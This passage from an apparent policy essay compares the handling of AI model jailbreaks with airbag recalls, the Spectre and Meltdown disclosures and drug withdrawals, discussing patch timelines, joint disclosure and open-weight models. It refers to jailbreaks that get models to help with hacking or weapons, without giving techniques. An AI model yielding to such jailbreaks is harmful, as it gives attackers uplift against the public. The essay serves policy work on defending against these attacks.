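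Testing missed at least one dangerous design. Before December 2015, Takata hadn't recalled one type of driver's-side inflator because none had ruptured in tests, which included 1,900 on parts from the most humid region. That month, one of these inflators killed a driver in South Carolina, which NHTSA didn't yet count as part of that region. If 1,900 randomly chosen inflators all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 630 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). In a million cars, that would be nearly 1,600 dangerous inflators.

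Common deadlines also didn't make every manufacturer cooperate. NHTSA complained that some were slow to notify customers and some described the recall as unimportant. Others had enough parts but didn't say so in the public database where owners could look up their cars. An independent monitor collected data from all the manufacturers, which made it easier to see which ones were falling behind.

### Spectre and Meltdown

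Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in a fast memory called the cache. Spectre and Meltdown are flaws that let an attacker use those traces to work out passwords and other secrets. They affected chips from several competing companies, including Intel, AMD and Arm.

Researchers at Google told Intel about the flaws in June 2017. They normally give a company 90 days before publishing, but Intel (2018) told Congress that the researchers extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 so that the companies could prepare fixes together. The news leaked on 3 January, when many fixes were ready. Art Manion worked at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies coordinate such disclosures. In written testimony, Manion (2018) called the process "reasonably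 successful" and noted that competitors had cooperated.

Nobody recalled the processors. CERT/CC at first said that only a new processor would fully remove the flaws, but VentureBeat (2018) reported that CERT/CC dropped this advice a day later, possibly because no company was making an unaffected processor. CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) later called replacing chips already in use "not practical".

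The companies instead issued software and firmware updates, which slowed computers. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of the updates on a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A machine-learning task slowed by 16% and an image-processing task by 21%. In a test designed to show the worst case, writing to a local disk one byte at a time slowed by about half.

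Some early updates did more damage than that. One for Windows 7 accidentally let any user take complete control of the computer, and another stopped some machines with AMD chips from starting. Manion advised users to consider whether they needed the updates. Cloud companies had the most to gain from them because their customers share machines, while an individual at home might gain little.

The main complaint afterwards was about secrecy. The US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws on the day they became public. According to MeriTalk, IBM was the only company that reported telling the government earlier. CyberScoop reported that the Chinese company Huawei had known before the public did. Companies had some reason to hesitate, since a government can be both a customer and a regulator, and it is hard to decide which governments to tell. Manion still thought they should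 have told the US government sooner.

### Repairs that are never complete

A carmaker can permanently remove the Takata defect from a car by installing a different kind of inflator. Jailbreaks are more like the processor flaw Spectre, because researchers kept finding new versions of it. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) reports that fixes often covered only the best-known variants. In *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens (2022) found that newer hardware had reduced the slowdown from some fixes tenfold, but even the most recent processors were still vulnerable to other attacks.

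Companies kept selling processors throughout the Spectre and Meltdown episode. This is a useful precedent for repair on notice, under which a developer has to block only the known techniques. But the two flaws exposed data, and the SANS Internet Storm Center noted that they had only a medium severity score, so the precedent is much weaker for a jailbreak that could get people killed.

Developers can also repair a hosted model much faster than a carmaker can repair cars. Anthropic can update Fable 5 for every user at once, while a carmaker has to persuade millions of owners to visit a garage. A schedule lasting years, like NHTSA's, would be much too slow for a hosted model. Ranking repairs by danger is still useful because engineers and outside testers can't work on every jailbreak at once. As with the cars, the ranking should not depend on which company made the product, so a developer might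 have one jailbreak at the top of the list and another near the bottom.

An AI regulator can try the same jailbreak on several models within days, so it has much less excuse than a drug regulator for acting against one product without testing the others. In the Vioxx trial, the difference in heart problems began to appear only after about 18 months. The FDA had to act before it could rank the competing drugs by heart risk, because the trials needed to compare them would have taken years.

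### Patients, drivers and attackers

The argument that restricting a product does little good because people will switch to substitutes is much weaker for drugs than for AI models. Someone who can no longer buy Bextra wants the safest painkiller that works, so withdrawing a drug can protect patients even if its substitutes share some of the risk, as long as they lack the danger specific to it. An attacker who loses access to a model, by contrast, wants the most harmful one still available.

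Warnings work for drugs but not for jailbreaks. A boxed warning helps patients and doctors because they want to avoid the harm, but a label saying that a model will help with hacking would attract criminals. The label might help a company using the model decide how closely to supervise it, but the people most at risk are usually strangers who never see it.

Attackers also make it harder to judge risk from past tests. An attacker deliberately looks for prompts that the developer missed, whereas humidity affects airbag inflators regardless of which ones engineers tested. Anthropic's report that testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 after thousands of hours is good evidence that one was hard to find. But we can't estimate a failure rate from that result, as we can from 1,900 airbag tests, because the next attacker won't choose prompts at random.

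### Defects that nobody can recall

The comparison with recalls is weakest for open-weight models, because a criminal who has downloaded one has no reason to install a better safeguard. A drug company can stop supplying pharmacies, and most drivers will accept a free repair once they understand the danger. Processors already in use were harder to replace, but their owners still had a reason to install the updates.

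In response to Spectre, companies that hadn't designed the faulty chips changed their browsers and operating systems to make attacks less likely to work. Similarly, if an open-weight model can find a hole in a widely used program, the program's owner can close the hole without changing the model. This approach is little help against biological weapons, because there is no equally quick way to protect the public from a virus. For dangers like that, regulators would have to act before the developer publishes the weights.

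### Telling rivals about a jailbreak

The joint disclosure used for Spectre would work well for a jailbreak that affects several hosted models, especially if the finder also told a government testing centre. The secrecy could last days instead of months, because the developers can deploy fixes themselves. Secrecy would protect less if people had already downloaded an affected open-weight model, but it would still give the developers of hosted models time to respond.

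Manion warned that fairness is hard to achieve even when companies cooperate. One company usually has its fix ready before the others, and if it announces the fix early, attackers learn what to try on its rivals. Coordinators sometimes leave out a company that they don't trust to keep the flaw secret. For AI models, that decision would be awkward if the excluded company were Chinese, since its users would stay exposed and its government might suspect a political motive. The decision would be easier to defend if it came from a neutral coordinator with published criteria than from a group of American competitors.

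Joint disclosure could also have produced better evidence in June. If Amazon had sent its technique to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, each could have reported how its own models responded. Anthropic had an interest in finding that its rivals' models gave the same help, and the rivals had the opposite interest. Officials could have compared the results and asked CAISI to test whatever the companies disagreed about.
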